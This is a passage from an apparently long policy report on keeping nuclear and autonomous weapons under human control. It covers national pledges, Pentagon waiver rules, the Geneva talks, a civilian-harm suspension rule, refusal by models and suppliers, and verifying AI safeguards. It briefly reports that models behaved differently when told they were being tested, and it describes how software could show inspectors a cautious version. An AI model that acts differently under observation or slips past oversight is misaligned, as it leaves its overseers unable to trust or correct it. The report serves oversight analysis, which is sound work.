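| Pakistan | Supports human control over "employment decisions"; endorsed a 2024 summit text with the broader British and French wording | Yes, through the summit text |
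| Russia | Human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | Not explicitly |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | Not explicitly |

The Chinese wording comes from the joint statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Software could assess an alarm, draft the options and recommend one without breaking that promise, as long as a person made the final choice. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step. In a white paper a year later, China added that relevant weapons systems should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That addresses an unauthorised launch, but a leader who believes a false alarm can still give an authorised order.

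The broader promises are also open to dispute. A program that discards weak alarms before an officer sees them helps inform the president's decision, but a government could deny that it is "critical". The term has no agreed definition, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Russia has opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

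The UN General Assembly tried to extend the promise to the whole command system. Resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025, urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI-enabled command, control and communications systems under human control and oversight, and that prevent these systems from starting a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not binding, and a government could still treat its warning sensors as separate from its command system.

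The current American statute, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is narrower. In this section of the annual defence law, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording protects the steps after minute 17 in Blair's timetable, when officers format, authenticate and carry out an order. For the earlier steps, when judgment can still catch a false warning, Congress mainly encouraged AI, saying it could improve the security of early-warning networks and the efficiency of planning, among other things. The section contains no penalty or duty to report.

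None of these governments has promised to pause. A president could approve a machine's recommendation in ten seconds and still satisfy every wording in the table that concerns the decision itself.

### Who can waive the American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the directive does not require a person to control each shot. A commander can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

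The directive also contains a pause, which requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. These limits do not cover every doubt about what the target is. In 2003 the Patriot's software misclassified aircraft that were within the area it was defending, so a rule about time and area would not have stopped the system.

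Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before its first use in operations. Any of them can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need". The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

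Congress, notified after 30 days, can question a waiver but not prevent what happens under it in the meantime. At the pace of the war with Iran, forces could carry out thousands of strikes in that time. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a waiver can last longer than expected without a new notice, and suggest requiring regular updates. Still, unlike the nuclear promises, the rule specifies who can remove the safeguard and creates a record when they do.

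The directive may be changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but it is unclear whether the deadline was met. A memo from January gives some idea of the priorities. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

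Congress was considering stricter rules in its drafts of the next defence law. The House version would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version is stricter and has more detailed standards, but it does not directly address the waiver, so it leaves open who could set those standards aside.

### What Geneva began

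International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted.

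At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the expert group's chair listed elements that all its members had accepted. They include requirements for human judgment and control, and for people to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. Russia told the same meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Under that approach, a state could call almost any arrangement human control, and nobody else could show that it had broken the rule.

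The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Russia had objected to both phrases, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

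Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty without Russia or the United States could set a standard for other countries, but it would not restrain the two largest nuclear powers.

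Even a binding text might leave out much of the problem, because the UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That description excludes the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo, and any targeting software whose recommendations a person approves.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

Brian Hudson's proposal in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* would cover that kind of software. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its managers agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they fix the problem.

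The laws of war already require forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. Hudson's rule would suspend the tool as well as the attack, without commanders having to decide that they had made a mistake. The House bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations, but it contains no automatic suspension.

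Setting the trigger is difficult. Hudson reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If one strike in 1,000 caused grave civilian harm, the suspension would be triggered 13 or 14 times. At two weeks each, one after another, these suspensions would keep the software out of comparable missions for about half a year. Supporters could reply that a system with that record should be out of use. But such long suspensions would give commanders a strong reason to dispute the evidence, so someone outside the chain of command would have to judge whether it was credible. An enemy could also invent casualties to trigger a suspension.

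Suspending the software might not be enough either. In the Minab strike, the error was in the military's records, and planners working by hand could have used the same records the next day. The pause would need to cover every target that relied on data of the same age and source until someone had checked that data.

### Refusal by a model or its supplier

Software companies have added a possible veto point that earlier commanders did not face. A model can decline a request, or its maker can refuse to sell it for certain uses.

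Refusal by the model has so far been a weak safeguard in tests. Jensen and colleagues found that models rarely refused in their nuclear-policy benchmark. GLM-4.7, which had the most refusals and invalid answers combined, refused five times in 47,570 runs. The models were choosing between policy options, but an order to pick a target might draw more refusals. An analyst may also want a research tool that rarely refuses.

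A model also has only the information that its user and data sources supply. If a school is recorded as a "naval base", the model has no basis for objecting, while a soldier outside the building can see that it is a school. Whoever controls the model can often change its instructions or retrain it to refuse less, whereas a commander has to persuade or replace a soldier who refuses.

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disagreed over whether a supplier could veto military uses of its software. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in February that current models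 were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the software for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company dictating terms for its operations. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling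 still stood in mid-November.

The government has a good argument against a veto that a company could use during an operation. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a commander who relies on software needs to know it will keep working. The argument is weaker against limits that a company states before the sale. A supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails, and a buyer who dislikes the limits can choose another supplier.

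That last point also shows how little one supplier can prevent. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June urged closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. The memorandum also ordered a review of buying procedures so that the military could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. If five companies could do a job and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A shared industry standard could make a joint refusal more likely, but it would also give the government more reason to build its own model.

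Anthropic's limits also apply to kinds of use, not to doubt about a particular piece of evidence. They would not have stopped the Chinese ship report, because asking a chatbot about a cargo manifest is neither mass surveillance nor an autonomous attack. A supplier's refusal can keep a system out of a role it is unfit for, but once the system is in use, the pause has to come from something else.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models comes closer to a pause. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around its rules. For example, a rule might require an agent to check every target against a current list of schools and hospitals. If the list was unavailable, the agent would have to report that it could not finish, even if it could have used an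 old copy. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's rule would protect a safeguard from the machine, but not from a person with authority to change the rules. Anthropic meant its limits to bind the customer as well, which is why the Pentagon objected. A government that wants to stop its own commanders from casually removing a pause will need to restrict them by law, because neither the machine nor its supplier is likely to restrain them for long.

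### Why rivals can't easily check software

During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Software is much harder to check. A government could show inspectors a cautious program and run a different one, or change a threshold after they left. A rival with full access to the code would also learn which signals make the system wait, and could imitate them before an attack.

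Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes several measures, including keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. Inspectors could check for a physical connection more easily than they could evaluate a neural network. But they would need access to some of the country's most secret facilities, and they could not rule out a second connection. Physical separation also would not stop an officer from reading the software's false assessment and relaying it to those with launch authority.

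Two governments could instead run their systems on the same simulated alarms and compare the results. Each would learn something about its own software, and they might discover that they understood "human control" differently. The results would be weak evidence about the other side's system, because that government could submit a more cautious version than the one it uses. Even the version in use might behave differently in a test, since one sentence about a test in Chupilkin's experiment changed how readily models would start a war.

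Satellite images can show some practices, such as keeping bombers waiting beside a runway or submarines in port. If a force needs hours to prepare for launch, a mistaken program can't launch it in minutes, whatever its code contains. But not every such practice is visible from outside, because a silo looks the same from above whether its safety switch is open or closed.

| Method | What it could show | How a government could get round it |
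|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No connection between warning software and launch equipment at the site | Add one later, or keep a second system elsewhere |
| Shared test scenarios | How one version of the software handles agreed false alarms | Submit a more cautious version |
| Observing alert levels | Whether some forces could launch within minutes | Raise the alert level in a crisis, or hide the preparations |

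Observable practices are the most reliable of the three between rivals, because checking them doesn't require trusting what the other side says about its software. They can also change fastest, but a change serves as a warning. Kimball's proposed freeze on missile launchers and bombers would also be fairly easy to check from a distance. It wouldn't change the software, but it might make governments more willing to discuss the software.

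### Promises that someone could check

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A safeguard is checkable if it names a piece of equipment or an action and an observer could detect that the government had broken it.

| Broad promise | A version that someone could check |
|---|---|
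| Humans will control the decision to launch | Warning software has no data connection to launch equipment |
| Humans will control what informs the decision | An officer records a reading of the raw sensor data before seeing the software's assessment |
| Commanders will use appropriate judgment | Two officers must agree to switch off the hold, and the system records their names and reasons |

The third version also specifies who may override the pause. Requiring two officers has the same weakness as requiring a second official's consent to a launch, so each officer would need a named substitute. Overrides would soon become routine if nobody outside the command saw them, so the record should go to someone who can act on it and does not answer to the officers, such as a legislative committee or the independent experts who carry out a fail-safe review.

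Domestic checks are the easiest place to start, because a government need not show its secrets to a rival. The United States has begun with its defence law for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But the law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a program that a few dozen missile-warning officers use might not qualify. Congress could close this gap by covering any system that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons, however few people use it.

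To inform other countries, Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI in their command systems and on their safeguards. The reports would be unverified at first, but others could compare specific claims with later events. After a false alarm, a government could release a record showing when its software paused, who examined the evidence and whether anyone switched the pause off. This would reveal much less than releasing the code, and the other side could compare the times with its own satellite data.
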